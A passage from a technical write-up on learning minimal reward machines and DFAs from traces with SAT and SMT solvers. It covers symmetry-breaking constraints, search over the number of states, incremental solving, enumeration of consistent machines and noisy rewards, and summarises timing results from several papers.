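With n = 3, this fixes the names of all the states. In general, a clique of k prefixes that includes ε leaves (n−k)! ways to number the states. For a ten-state machine and a clique of six, 24 of the 362,880 numberings remain.

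Finding the largest clique is itself NP-complete, but any clique helps, so Heule and Verwer use a greedy search. It starts from the node with the most edges and repeatedly adds the best-connected node that is joined to all those already chosen. They also found that they could get larger cliques on average by finding one clique among the accepted nodes and another among the rejected nodes, then combining the two. The union is a clique because every accepted node conflicts with every rejected one.

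The rewards for a single event can split prefixes into incompatible groups, as accept/reject marks would if reward traces had them. In the button sample, b earned 1 after a and 0 after ε, ab and aba. Every prefix in one group is incompatible with every prefix in the other, so combining the clique {a} from the first group with the clique {ε, ab} from the second gives the clique of size 3.

When the clique method is applied to the reward-machine encoding instead of DFAs, the greedy search should start from ε, because this encoding fixes ε to the initial state v0. A clique without ε, such as {a, aba}, may contain a prefix that can share v0, and giving that prefix a different state can rule out correct machines.

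To force a four-state machine into v1 after a, the program should add the negative clauses ¬x(a, v0), ¬x(a, v2) and ¬x(a, v3), which leave v1 as the only possible state. The positive clause x(a, v1) is not enough, because surplus x variables may also be true. The machine could still be in v3 after a, with v1 as a spare copy of v3 that no trace reaches.

Comparing continuations also misses some pairs that can't share a state. Suppose a sample consists of b with reward 0 and aab with rewards 0, 0, 1. The only continuation that ε and a have in common is a, which earned 0 both times. Yet if ε and a shared a state, a would lead from that state back to itself, so aa would end there too, and b would have to earn both 0 and 1 from that state. Heule and Verwer's test finds such conflicts by merging the two nodes, then merging any children that the same symbol now reaches, until it finds a contradiction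 or has no merges left. This takes more computation per pair but can give a larger clique.

Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager (2026), in *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata*, call two prefixes "apart" when a common continuation proves they differ, and "incompatible" when no automaton can merge them. Their algorithm queries a teacher about chosen strings and maintains a growing clique of pairwise-apart prefixes. The SMT encoding gives the states of these prefixes the lowest numbers. As an optimisation, they require only that the prefixes in the clique be pairwise incompatible, which admits more prefixes.

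How much a clique helps depends on the sample. Traces record a reward at every step, which gives more chances to find a difference than one label per string. But if nearly all rewards are 0, few pairs differ, so the clique is small and leaves most of the numberings in place. The method fails if some recorded rewards may be wrong, since a difference between two rewards then proves nothing.

### Numbering the states breadth-first

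Ulyantsev and colleagues instead constrain how the machine's states are numbered, regardless of the sample. The numbers must follow the order in which breadth-first search finds the states, starting from the initial state and following each state's transitions in a fixed order of event labels. Each machine has exactly one such numbering, and the constraints rule out all others.

They need three kinds of auxiliary variables, for states vi and vj with i < j:

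- t(i, j) is true if some event label leads from vi to vj.
- parent(i, j) is true if the search discovers vj from vi.
- first(ℓ, i, j) is true if ℓ is the earliest event label, in the fixed order, that leads from vi to vj.

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Definition of t | t(i, j) holds exactly when d(vi, ℓ, vj) holds for some ℓ |
| The parent is the lowest-numbered state with a transition to vj | parent(i, j) holds exactly when t(i, j) ∧ ¬t(i−1, j) ∧ … ∧ ¬t(0, j) |
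| Every state except v0 has a parent with a smaller number | parent(0, j) ∨ … ∨ parent(j−1, j), for j ≥ 1 |
| Parents come in the same order as their children | parent(i, j) → ¬parent(k, j+1), for k < i |
| Definition of first | first(ℓ, i, j) holds exactly when d(vi, ℓ, vj) holds and d(vi, ℓ′, vj) fails for every earlier ℓ′ |
| Children of one parent come in the order of their labels | parent(i, j) ∧ parent(i, j+1) ∧ first(ℓ, i, j) → ¬first(ℓ′, i, j+1), for every ℓ′ earlier than ℓ |

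If there are only two event labels, a state has at most two children, and the earlier label must lead to the child with the smaller number. The single formula parent(i, j) ∧ parent(i, j+1) → d(vi, a, vj) then replaces the last two constraints, and the program doesn't need the first variables.

In the button task with n = 3 and a before b, only v0 can be the parent of v1, so some event must lead directly from v0 to v1. The renamed copy of the button machine violates this constraint because, from v0, a leads to v2 and b leads back to v0. The sample leaves the target of b in v0 free, so the solver could redirect b to v1. But v0 would then be the parent of both v1 and v2, and the last formula would require a to lead to v1. Every solution therefore has the machine in v1 after a, and so in v2 after ab.

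For n = 3 the constraints add 6 variables and 19 clauses, which brings the full formula to 57 variables and 130 clauses.

A programmer can check them by counting solutions. Each time the solver finds a solution, the program adds a clause that forbids that combination of values for the d and o variables, until no solutions remain. For X and n = 3, there are 108 different consistent machines, since the button machine's four free transitions allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 6 combinations of targets and rewards. The count is 216 without symmetry breaking and should be 108 with it.

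The twelve clauses that fix the formula to the known button machine give a second test. With these clauses added, the formula should be satisfiable under the state names used so far and unsatisfiable when v1 and v2 are swapped.

#### Does the rule change the smallest n?

The parent constraint rules out unreachable states, which the original formula allowed. The smallest n stays the same, because a minimal machine has no unreachable states. (If it had any, one could delete them and get a smaller machine.)

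The formula remains satisfiable for every larger n. We can no longer pad a machine with unreachable states, but we can always add a reachable one. A search tree connects n states with only n−1 transitions, and a machine with m event labels has mn transitions, so at least one lies outside the tree. We copy that transition's target, with the same outgoing transitions and rewards, and redirect the transition to the copy. The machine now has n+1 reachable states and outputs the same rewards as before.

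### Depth-first numbering, and why cliques don't mix with either

Depth-first search follows each new state's transitions before it returns to the remaining transitions of the previous state. Suppose v0 goes to state A on a and to state B on b, and A goes to state C on a. Breadth-first search numbers these states in the order A, B, C, and depth-first search numbers them in the order A, C, B. Both searches number the button machine's states the same way because those states form a chain.

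The depth-first constraints use the same variables. The parent of vj is now the highest-numbered earlier state with a transition to vj, because the search follows every transition from a later state before returning to an earlier one. If vi is the parent of vj, the search has finished with every state vk between them by the time it reaches vj, so vk can't have a transition to any state after vj. That gives parent(i, j) → ¬t(k, q) for i < k < j < q. The label-order rule has to cover every pair of a state's children, not just consecutively numbered ones, because one child's descendants may be numbered between it and the next child. With m event labels, the number of clauses grows as n⁴ + n³m², compared with n³ + n²m² for breadth-first numbering.

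Neither ordering works with a fixed clique, because the clique method numbers states before the solver starts, while a search order derives the numbers from transitions the solver has yet to choose. Suppose a program assigns ab to v1 and a to v2, which is valid for the clique method alone. Breadth-first numbering with a before b requires the state after a to be v1, so the combined formula is unsatisfiable for every n, and the loop that raises n never ends.

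If b comes before a in the fixed order, the problem is harder to notice because the formula is satisfiable for n = 3. But every solution is a machine in which b leads from v0 to v1, the state that should come after the reward, so pressing b at the start can forfeit the reward. Such a machine fits X because no trace in X continues after an initial b, but the constraints have excluded the true machine. Any other constraint that assigns a number to a particular state risks the same error.

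The incompatibility graph still provides a lower bound on n and redundant clauses that keep conflicting prefixes in different states. Neither depends on how the states are numbered, so both work with either search order.

### How much time it saves

Ulyantsev and colleagues compared the three methods on random DFAs with two input symbols. For each number of states N from 10 to 20, they generated 100 problems with 50N strings each and gave every run 3,600 seconds. The mean times, rounded to whole seconds, were:

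| States | Clique | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 158 | 80 | 80 |
| 11 | 337 | 109 | 110 |
| 12 | 684 | 152 | 160 |
| 13 | 1,146 | 196 | 201 |
| 14 | – | 254 | 301 |
| 15 | – | 333 | 406 |
| 16 | – | 560 | 825 |
| 17 | – | 632 | 1,218 |
| 18 | – | 686 | 1,722 |
| 19 | – | 779 | 2,294 |
| 20 | – | 903 | – |

A dash means that fewer than 50 of the 100 runs finished. Where only some runs finished, the mean probably understates the difficulty.

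Breadth-first numbering is twice as fast as the clique method at 10 states and almost six times as fast at 13. A growing gap is expected, because the clique method leaves (n−k)! copies and breadth-first numbering leaves none. The table doesn't include a solver without symmetry breaking, but in the same paper's experiments with noisy strings, breadth-first constraints made proofs that n was too small more than twenty times faster in the easiest cases.

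In 2019, Zakirzyanov, Morgado and colleagues, in *Efficient Symmetry Breaking for SAT-based Minimum DFA Inference*, tested a more compact version of the breadth-first constraints on larger DFAs, again with two symbols and 50 strings per state. They ran 100 problems at each size with a limit of 600 seconds. Selected results, with unfinished runs counted as 600 seconds:

| States | Original constraints: mean time | Solved | Compact constraints: mean time | Solved |
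|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 148.3 | 100 | 91.9 | 100 |
| 28 | 317.9 | 100 | 268.9 | 99 |
| 32 | 506.5 | 76 | 447.4 | 86 |
| 34 | 591.1 | 13 | 569.9 | 41 |
| 36 | 600.0 | 0 | 594.8 | 12 |

Of all 900 problems, the original constraints solved 678, the new version solved 731, and Heule and Verwer's program dfasat solved 51. The new version also included extra pruning constraints, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the smaller formula. The difference from dfasat is even harder to attribute to one cause, because the comparison is between two complete programs.

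Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe (2024), in *DFAMiner*, report far longer times than the 2019 experiment for what should be similar problems. They also used two symbols and 50 strings per state, with a limit of 1,200 seconds. DFA-Inductor, which implements the method of Ulyantsev and colleagues, averaged 850 seconds on 13-state problems and solved 74% of them, but it solved only 6% of 15-state problems. In the 2019 experiment, a program of the same name solved every 20-state problem in under four minutes.

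Times can be compared within one of these tables but not between papers, because the papers used different solvers and may also have used different implementations and random strings. For example, the mean time for breadth-first numbering at 20 states fell from 903 seconds in the 2016 paper to 148 seconds in the 2019 paper, even though both used the same processor model. DFAMiner was about three times faster than DFA-Inductor because it merges equivalent nodes of the prefix tree before it writes the formula. Dell'Erba and colleagues leave the compact constraints of Zakirzyanov and colleagues for future work.

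In the 2024 figures, DFA-Inductor took an average of 0.3 seconds for five states and 0.7 for six, so there was little time left to save on small reward machines. At ten states it took 51 seconds. If that rose to several minutes, it would noticeably slow an agent that calls the solver after every surprising episode.

### When there are many event labels

All these experiments used two input symbols, whereas a reward machine over seven propositions can have 128 event labels. The general breadth-first constraints contain clauses for every pair of labels, so 128 labels, which form 8,128 pairs, produce about 130,000 clauses for a five-state machine.

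That is tolerable because a hundred long episodes can produce 2.5 million propagation clauses for the same machine, so symmetry breaking would add around 5%. But ten propositions give 1,024 possible labels, and the pairs of labels alone require 8.4 million clauses.

The simplest remedy is to include only the labels that occur in the sample, as with the rest of the formula. Zakirzyanov and colleagues provide another, which reduces the growth from n³ + n²m² to n²m. Their main device is a chain of auxiliary variables. Instead of comparing label ℓ with every earlier label, the formula has a variable that is true if no label up to ℓ leads from vi to vj. Its value depends only on ℓ itself and on the corresponding variable for the label before ℓ. For five states and 1,024 labels, this brings the 8.4 million clauses down to roughly a hundred thousand. (Anyone who copies the formulas from the preprint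 should check them first: one of the chain definitions has "or" where its stated meaning requires "and".)

The pruning constraints follow from the shape of a search tree. With m event labels, v0 has at most m children, so it can be the parent only of v1 to vm. More generally, vi cannot be the parent of any state numbered above (i+1)m. The tree also gives each state a minimum distance from v0. With two labels, v3 is at least two steps from v0, so x(λ, v3) must be false for every prefix λ with fewer than two labels.

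These rules help a lot with two symbols but very little with 128, because a single state could then be the parent of all the others, and every state other than v0 could be one step away. The gains measured for the 2019 version may therefore not carry over to reward machines with many labels, though its smaller formula would matter more there.

### What reward-machine learners do

The same problem arises for a different kind of automaton in *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021). Their method, ISA, learns subgoal automata, which record progress towards a goal. Each edge is labelled with a propositional formula over the high-level events. For example, an edge labelled "a and not b" applies whenever a occurs without b. A learner based on answer set programming, a form of logic programming, searches for the formulas,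 given the number of states and a maximum number of edges from one state to another.

A subgoal automaton has an initial state, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure. These have fixed roles, so only the other states are interchangeable. In one of the paper's examples, an office task in which the agent has to visit several places, three states are interchangeable, so there are six copies of each automaton that differ only in their state names.

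States are harder to order when edges carry formulas. A single edge can cover many event labels, so "the earliest label that leads to this state" no longer identifies an edge directly, and the ordering has to compare formulas. If the encoding numbers the parallel edges between two states, swapping those numbers produces more copies of the same machine, even when every state keeps its name.

A 2020 version of the method required each trace to visit the automaton's states in increasing order. This removes copies, but taken literally it also excludes any automaton that returns to an earlier state, which a repeating task may need. In 2021, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues instead used a search order, as in the SAT constraints, which does not depend on the states that the traces visit. Their mechanism keeps at least one version of every automaton, and they report that it reduces the time needed to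 find one that fits the traces.

The formula that Neider and colleagues use for reward machines breaks no symmetries beyond fixing the initial state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) follows the SAT encoding of Xu and colleagues and includes clauses that allow only one numbering of each machine's states, but its algorithm infers a DFA, not a reward machine, to track a hidden change in the environment's dynamics. The breadth-first constraints can also be added to the reward machine formula without changing its other clauses, because they refer only to the d variables and their own auxiliary variables.

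## Finding the smallest number of states and reading off the machine

The basic search raises n from 1 until the formula has a solution, which for the button sample X happens at n = 3. The last two answers are enough to prove that three is the minimum, since the formula is satisfiable for n = 3 and unsatisfiable for n = 2. The result for n = 2 also rules out n = 1, because a formula that is satisfiable for some n is satisfiable for every larger n.

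If the solver runs out of time at n − 1 states and then finds a machine with n states, n is only an upper bound on the minimum. The program should report this case separately. In Ulyantsev and colleagues' pseudocode, the loop checks only whether the answer was "SAT", so it tries the next size after a timeout just as it does after an unsatisfiable result. A later result can sometimes rule out the size that timed out. For example, if the solver times out at five states but proves six unsatisfiable, then five are impossible too.

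### Where to start, and in which direction to search

It is better to start the search at the size of the clique in the incompatibility graph than at n = 1. For X the clique has size 3, so the first call succeeds and the solver never has to prove a formula unsatisfiable. When the clique is smaller than the minimum number of states, the solver still has to prove that the formula for one state fewer than the minimum is unsatisfiable.

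The number of prefixes with continuations, four for X, is always an upper bound. Merging states greedily, as Xu and colleagues did in their experiments, usually gives a lower one. With both bounds, the program can also count down or use binary search. Suppose the clique has 4 prefixes, the heuristic finds a machine with 20 states, and the true minimum is 8:

| Strategy | Sizes tried | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
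|---|---|---|---|
| Count up from 1 | 1 to 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Count up from the clique | 4 to 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Count down from the heuristic | 19 to 7 | 12 | 1 |
| Binary search | 12, 8, 6, 7 | 2 | 2 |

All four strategies have to refute n = 7, and this is usually the most expensive call. Ulyantsev and colleagues timed such refutations on samples with 1% of the accept/reject marks flipped, where the true DFA had one state more than the formula allowed. The mean time was 11.6 seconds for five states, 110 for six and 995 for seven. If every extra state multiplies the time by nine, all the smaller refutations together add only about an eighth to the cost of the last one. Binary search can then save very little, and it has to solve a 12-state formula with more than twice as many propagation clauses as the 8-state one. (The flipped marks make these formulas harder than exact ones, and each size had its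 own random samples, so the factor of nine is only a rough guide.)

This may be why counting up from a lower bound is, according to Zakirzyanov and colleagues, the most widely used approach. They also mention searching without an upper bound, for example by doubling n until the formula is satisfiable, and then finishing with a binary search. For a five-state machine, doubling means solving for eight states, so this approach makes more sense for large machines.

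Counting down instead gives the program a consistent machine from the start, so it can stop whenever the agent needs one. It can also skip sizes. If the solver returns a 12-state machine that reads events in only ten of its states when run on the traces, the program can remove the other two and try nine states next.

In *A Hybrid Approach for Exact Solving of Minimum Consistent-DFA Generation Problem*, Inui and Aizawa combine a heuristic upper bound with a lower bound from a maximum clique, which they find with an integer programming solver. They report half the computation time of the earlier SAT method on benchmark problems. They changed both the clique search and the bounds, so the total time doesn't show which change helped.

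A heuristic can safely supply an upper bound on the number of states, but if it merges prefixes before the solver starts, the result may not be minimal. *Chaining Heuristic and Exact Methods for DFA Identification* (Chirov, 2025) studies this combination in the program FlexFringe. The heuristic fixes some states, and the solver tries to fit the remaining nodes into them plus a user-chosen number of extra states. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no machine of that size agrees with the merges already made, but a smaller machine with other merges may exist. On data from the StaMInA competition, the combined method found smaller DFAs than merging alone, although they did not consistently do better on the test strings.

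### Keeping the solver running while n grows

The simplest program starts a new solver for each number of states n, which discards the clauses the previous solver learned from conflicts. An incremental solver accepts new clauses between calls and keeps the ones it has learned. However, it can't simply delete a clause, because learned clauses may depend on the deleted one.

Most of the reward machine formula can stay in place when a new state vn joins v0 to vn−1:

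| Constraint | What happens when vn is added |
|---|---|
| Initial state | keep, and add ¬x(ε, vn) |
| At least one target | replace, because vn is now a possible target |
| At most one target | keep, and add the pairs that involve vn |
| Exactly one reward | keep, and add the clauses for vn |
| Run propagation | keep, and add the clauses where p or q is vn |
| Reward agreement | keep, and add the clauses for vn |
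| Breadth-first numbering | keep, and add the clauses for vn |

For X, going from two states to three keeps 50 of the 54 clauses, retracts four and adds 61, not counting the numbering constraints. The numbering constraints never need retracting because a state's parent always has a smaller number. In Heule and Verwer's colouring encoding, the "at least one colour" clauses also need replacing.

The usual way to retract a clause is to give it an activation literal. For n = 2, the program writes

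¬active2 ∨ d(v0, a, v0) ∨ d(v0, a, v1)

and calls the solver under the assumption that active2 is true. An assumption holds for one call only. When the solver learns a clause that depends on this one, the learned clause also contains ¬active2, unless it also follows without it. To move on to n = 3, the program adds the clause ¬active2 permanently. This satisfies the old clause and everything learned from it, so they no longer have any effect.

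On the button sample with two states, the solver finds that x(a, v0) is false, because b earned different rewards after ε and after a. This doesn't depend on the number of states, so the solver can keep it when a third state is added. The next step, that a must lead from v0 to v1, holds only because there is no third state, so it is dropped along with active2. Every refutation uses an "at least one target" clause, since a machine with no transitions satisfies the rest of the formula, so the solver can carry over only parts of a refutation.

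Another construction saves more of these parts. For each state p and event label ℓ, we add a variable later2(p, ℓ), which means that the target is v2 or a state with a higher number:

d(v0, a, v0) ∨ d(v0, a, v1) ∨ later2(v0, a)

For n = 2, the program assumes all these variables are false. For n = 3, it drops those assumptions and adds later2(v0, a) → d(v0, a, v2) ∨ later3(v0, a). The solver may have learned x(a, v1) ∨ later2(v0, a), which is still true and useful with three states. The drawback is that this method needs one assumption for each transition instead of one for the whole formula.

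It is less clear how much time this saves. *Построение минимального ДКА на основе сведения к SAT с использованием предположений* ("Building a minimal DFA by reduction to SAT using assumptions"), a Russian conference abstract by Zakirzyanov, proposes assumptions for DFA inference. But in their 2019 experiments, Zakirzyanov and colleagues started the solver from scratch at every size, so the results don't measure the gain from keeping it running while n grows. It is worth timing both versions before building a system around the incremental one.

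#### Adding the traces gradually

*Deterministic Finite Automata Learning Using Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Zakirzyanov, 2020) reports a measurement for a related use of incremental solving, where the program adds traces instead of states. The program starts with part of the sample, finds a DFA for it and checks this DFA against the remaining strings. It then adds some of the strings on which the DFA fails to the formula, and the solver continues. If the formula becomes unsatisfiable, the program increases n.

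The result is still minimal because a size that is too small for part of the sample is too small for all of it, and the final check covers every string. For the button task, we could start with the traces b and abb. The solver finds a two-state machine, but it outputs 1 at the end of abab, where the trace has 0. After the program adds abab, n = 2 is unsatisfiable and n = 3 gives a machine that reproduces all three traces.

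Zakirzyanov tested DFAs with 15 to 25 states. With 50 or 100 strings per state, the gradual method was slower overall because the solver had less information. With 200 or 500 strings per state, it needed fewer than half of the strings and took up to 30% less time on problems that both methods finished within 12 hours. The ordinary method failed to solve many of the large problems. The gradual method is unlikely to help a reward machine learner that has a few dozen traces, but it might help one that has thousands of long episodes.

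For reward machines, the program should first collect every event label and reward value in the sample. Otherwise, a trace added later could contain a reward that is missing from the "at least one reward" clauses, and the program would have to retract those clauses too.

### From the solution to a machine

A SAT solver returns a list of variable numbers, with a minus sign before each false variable. The program maps each number back to its variable and ignores the x variables. The true d variables give the transitions, and the true o variables give the rewards. If the encoding leaves out the "at least one reward" clauses, some free transitions may have no reward and need a default.

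The program then replays every trace from v0 and compares each output with the recorded reward. During the replay, it can also record the states in which the machine reads at least one event. A minimal machine has no other states, because if no trace reads an event in some state q, we can delete q, redirect its incoming transitions to any other state, and still fit the traces. If the replay finds such a state, n is too large. This check takes almost no extra computation, and it sometimes reveals that a timeout at a smaller n was wrongly treated as proof that no machine of that size fits.

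### Why 108 machines fit the button sample

The solver returns a minimal machine, but there may be many of them. In X, the clique fixes the names of the three states: the machine is in v0 at the start, in v1 after a and in v2 after ab. The traces then leave these options:

| Transition | Possible targets | Possible rewards | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in v0 | v1 | 0 | fixed by the names of the states |
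| b in v0 | v0, v1, v2 | 0 | every trace that uses it ends there |
| a in v1 | v0, v1, v2 | 0, 1 | no trace uses it |
| b in v1 | v2 | 1 | fixed by the names of the states |
| a in v2 | v0, v2 | 0 | the b that follows earns 0, so v1 is impossible |
| b in v2 | v0, v1, v2 | 0 | every trace that uses it ends there |

The choices are independent, so multiplying the number of options for each gives the 108 machines counted earlier. This count allows only the rewards 0 and 1. If the reward for a in v1 could be any real number, there would be infinitely many machines.

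All 108 machines describe different reward functions. In each one, every state is reachable and no two states behave alike, so two machines that always output the same rewards would have the same transitions. Which machine the solver returns depends on its internal heuristics and perhaps on a random seed, so updating the solver can change the agent's machine even with the same sample.

This freedom often comes from the last event of a trace. The sample contains the reward for that event but nothing after it, so the transition it takes can lead to any state unless another trace continues past the same transition.

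### Filling in free transitions

A program can leave these choices to the solver or fix them by a convention. The common conventions amount to guesses about the task.

A self-loop keeps the machine in its current state. Using one as the default assumes that an event makes no difference to the agent's progress until a trace shows otherwise. This is reasonable because in many tasks most events are irrelevant at any given time. It fails when an unseen event undoes progress. For example, if the agent never spills its coffee in the traces, the machine will stay in the state for having coffee even after a spill.

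The default for an unseen reward is usually 0. This suits tasks where most rewards are 0, but it is too high when every step gives −1, where the most common recorded reward would be a better choice. The default influences learning even before the agent uses the transition. In q-learning for reward machines, as Xu and colleagues describe it, each step updates the action values for every machine state, and σ supplies the reward for the states that the machine is not in. If the solver sets σ(v1, a) = 1, pressing a for the first time in v0 also raises the value of pressing a in v1.

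A third option sends every free transition to an extra sink state that always outputs 0 and that the machine never leaves. This assumes that anything unseen ends the task. It is a poor guess for the button task, because b in v0 would lead to the sink, and an agent that pressed b first could no longer earn the reward. It makes more sense when unseen events are probably illegal, as in models of software. The agent can also use the sink to detect when it has left the part of the machine that the traces cover. But the sink adds a fourth state to the button machine, so a program that reports the number of states should indicate whether it includes the sink.

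#### Writing the self-loop rule as clauses

Ulyantsev and colleagues introduce a variable used(p, ℓ), which is true exactly when some prefix-tree node in state p has an outgoing edge for ℓ. They add the rule ¬used(p, ℓ) → d(p, ℓ, p). For X, this rule fixes only the target of a in v1, which leaves 36 machines.

Reward machines need a stricter definition, in which an edge counts as used only if the trace continues after it. The b edges from v0 and v2 then also become self-loops, leaving four machines. Setting the unseen reward to 0 leaves two, the true button machine and the one that returns to v0 when it reads a in v2 and can later give the reward a second time.

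The encoding needs "at most one state" clauses for the x variables, because otherwise an extra x variable set to true could mark an unused transition as used. The program should add the self-loop rule only after it has found the smallest n, because the rule and breadth-first numbering together make the formulas for larger n unsatisfiable. For example, with n = 5, the four prefixes of X that have continuations can't reach five states, so a binary search that started at n = 5 would wrongly place the minimum above five.

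According to ecosyste.ms' page *dfa_identify*, the Python library dfa-identify can list the minimal DFAs in order of how many self-loops they have, starting with the most. For X, this preference would also make a a self-loop in v2, since the trace allows one there. Combined with a reward of 0 for a in v1, this leaves only the true button machine. The preference happens to suit this task, but it would pick the wrong machine if the real rule allowed a second reward after two more presses of a.

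### Listing all minimal machines

To list every minimal machine, the program blocks each solution it finds, as in the counting test for symmetry breaking. For X and n = 3, each blocking clause has 12 literals, the negations of the d and o variables that were true in that solution. Ulyantsev and colleagues block only the transitions, which works for their DFAs. Doing the same for reward machines would find only 54 of the 108, because it would find just one of any machines that differ only in the reward for a in v1.

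Ulyantsev and colleagues tested this on random DFAs with two input symbols, using the self-loop rule for unused transitions. They compared an incremental solver with one that restarted after every solution, and with a backtracking program that used no solver. Each row covers 100 problems with a limit of 3,600 seconds per run:

| States | Strings | Problems with several minimal DFAs | Restarting (s) | Incremental (s) | Backtracking (s) |
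|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 77 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 45 | 98 | 45.9 | 3.7 | 879.7 |
| 12 | 60 | 100 | 2,051.2 | 62.9 | – |
| 12 | 120 | 52 | 39.2 | 13.3 | – |
| 12 | 300 | 8 | 29.2 | 26.2 | – |

A dash means that fewer than half of the runs finished. The incremental solver was 33 times faster with 12 states and 60 strings, but only about 10% faster with 300 strings. This difference is expected if most of the gain comes from not repeating the search for each additional solution. Backtracking was as fast as the incremental solver for DFAs with six states, so someone who expects a small reward machine may not need a solver for this step.

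Listing every consistent machine becomes impractical when the traces leave many transitions unused. In a five-state machine with two reward values, each unused transition has ten possible combinations of next state and reward, so twenty unused transitions give 10^20 machines.

#### Finding out what the traces support

Often the program only needs to check whether all minimal machines give the same final reward for a particular sequence of events. It adds the sequence to the prefix tree without fixing the last reward, then calls the solver once for each possible value, using an assumption to set the reward to that value. If only one value is satisfiable, every minimal machine gives that reward. This check also avoids comparing states by name, since v3 in one machine may not correspond to v3 in another.

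In the button task, all 108 machines output 1 for the last event of ab, because X contains that step. For the last event of aab, the output is 1 in the 36 machines where a leads from v1 back to v1, and 0 in the other 72. The true reward is 1, so a majority vote would give the wrong output.

Voting can still help in practice. Heule and Verwer's program DFASAT generated many solutions and, as Chirov describes it, accepted a string if at least 10% of them did. If used to predict rewards of 1, this rule would get aab right. But it would get abaab wrong, because the true reward at the end is 0 and half of the 108 machines output 1 there. The share of machines that make a prediction depends on how many free transitions there are, so it shouldn't be read as a probability.

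Disagreement is more useful as a guide to which traces are missing. Four more episodes would settle every free transition in the button machine:

| New trace | Rewards | What it settles | Machines left |
|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 0, 0, 1 | a in v1 stays in v1 and earns 0 | 18 |
| abaab | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | a in v2 stays in v2 | 9 |
| abbab | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | b in v2 stays in v2 | 3 |
| bbab | 0, 0, 0, 1 | b in v0 stays in v0 | 1 |

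The remaining machine is the true one. It is unique only among three-state machines, because a larger machine can reproduce all seven traces and still differ from it on a longer sequence.

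## SMT encodings, noisy rewards and wrong event labels

The Boolean formula has a separate variable for each possible target and each possible reward of a transition, and extra clauses allow only one of each to be true. An SMT solver can work with the transition function δ and the reward function σ directly. It can also handle real numbers, which helps when the recorded rewards vary slightly between episodes.

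### A formula with functions

The encoding declares δ and σ as uninterpreted functions, which means that the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs. It also declares a constant s(λ) for each prefix λ in the tree, standing for the machine's state after λ. Smetsers's 2017 encodings of DFAs and Mealy machines use functions in a similar way. For the button sample X and n states, the whole formula is:

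| Constraint | Formula | Number for X |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | s(ε) = v0 | 1 |
| Step, for each edge from λ to λℓ | s(λℓ) = δ(s(λ), ℓ) | 6 |
| Reward, for each edge from λ to λℓ with reward r | σ(s(λ), ℓ) = r | 6 |
| Target, for each state p and event label ℓ | δ(p, ℓ) = v0 ∨ … ∨ δ(p, ℓ) = vn−1 | 2n |

That is 19 constraints for n = 3, compared with 111 clauses in the Boolean version. Only the target constraints depend on n, so only they need to change when the program adds a state. If the program also uses breadth-first numbering, each variable d(p, ℓ, q) becomes the equation δ(p, ℓ) = q, and the program must declare the constants v0 to vn−1 distinct.

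Inside the SMT solver, a SAT solver decides which equations should hold, and a second component checks whether they can hold together. If they can't, it returns the equations responsible as a new clause. With n = 2, the button sample leads to three such conflicts:

1. If s(a) = v0, then σ(s(a), b) = σ(v0, b), but the first is 1 and the second is 0. So s(a) = v1.
2. If s(ab) = s(a), then b must earn the same reward after both prefixes, but it earned 0 after ab and 1 after a. So s(ab) = v0.
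3. If s(ab) = v0, then s(aba) = δ(v0, a) = s(a), and b must earn the same reward after aba as after a. It earned 0 and 1, so two states are not enough.

The third conflict shows how the functions help, because it holds for every n regardless of which state a leads to. With the Boolean formula, a solver that puts ab in v0 has to derive the same contradiction separately for each possible target of a, unless the program has added clauses for incompatible prefixes.

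The SMT encoding adds work at every step, because the solver has to track which terms are equal. The solver must still try the possible targets one by one, and renamed copies of a machine are as much of a problem as with SAT. When the rewards take a few exact values, the problem is finite and a plain SAT solver is the natural choice. The SMT version is attractive as a second, independent implementation, because it is short and rules out some typical coding errors. For example, a function has only one value for each input, so nobody can forget the "at most one reward" clauses.

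SMT has a clearer advantage when there are many different rewards. For 20 transitions and 100 reward values, the Boolean formula needed 99,000 "at most one reward" clauses, while the SMT encoding needs none. An SMT formula can also use arithmetic to relate rewards, for example to require that one event's reward never exceeds another's, without listing all the values.

### What noise does to exact matching

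If the button task gives a reward between 0.9 and 1.3 instead of exactly 1, the sequence ab may receive 0.95 in one episode and 1.25 in another. The traces are then prefix-inconsistent, and no machine fits them.

If no sequence repeats, a consistent machine exists, but it grows with the data. For example, suppose the traces ab, aab and aaab end with rewards of 0.95, 1.25 and 1.1. Since the final b has a different reward in each trace, an exact machine must be in three different states after a, aa and aaa. Each longer run of a's that ends in a new reward adds another state, although the rule behind the rewards still needs only three states. The solver still finds the smallest machine that fits, but that machine mostly encodes the noise.

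Rounding doesn't reliably make nearly equal rewards match. To one decimal place, 1.04 rounds to 1.0 but 1.06 rounds to 1.1.

### Rewards within a known bound

Corazza and colleagues use stochastic reward machines, in which each transition outputs a probability distribution over a bounded interval instead of a fixed reward. The environment draws the reward from this distribution, while the event label still determines the next state. An ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval is a single point.

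The learner only has to find the means of the reward distributions, because two stochastic machines whose expected rewards agree after every sequence of event labels lead to the same optimal policy. It also requires a bound ε on how far a reward can lie from its mean. This bound can come from the tolerance of a sensor, for example.

The encoding is a mixture of SAT and SMT. It keeps the Boolean d and x variables, along with the clauses for the initial state, the targets and run propagation. The variables o(p, ℓ, r) give way to one real variable o(p, ℓ) for the mean reward of each transition, and reward agreement becomes

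x(λ, p) → |o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε

for each recorded reward r on the edge from λ to λℓ.

With ε = 0.2, a reward of 0.95 requires a mean between 0.75 and 1.15, and a reward of 1.25 requires one between 1.05 and 1.45. Both can come from the same transition, with any mean from 1.05 to 1.15. Rewards of 0.8 and 1.3 cannot, because the first requires a mean of at most 1.0 and the second a mean of at least 1.1. A set of rewards can share a transition exactly when the largest and smallest differ by at most 2ε. The program therefore needs to store only the smallest and largest reward on each edge of the prefix tree. If they differ by more than 2ε on a single edge, no machine of any size fits, and either ε is too small or the events are too coarse.

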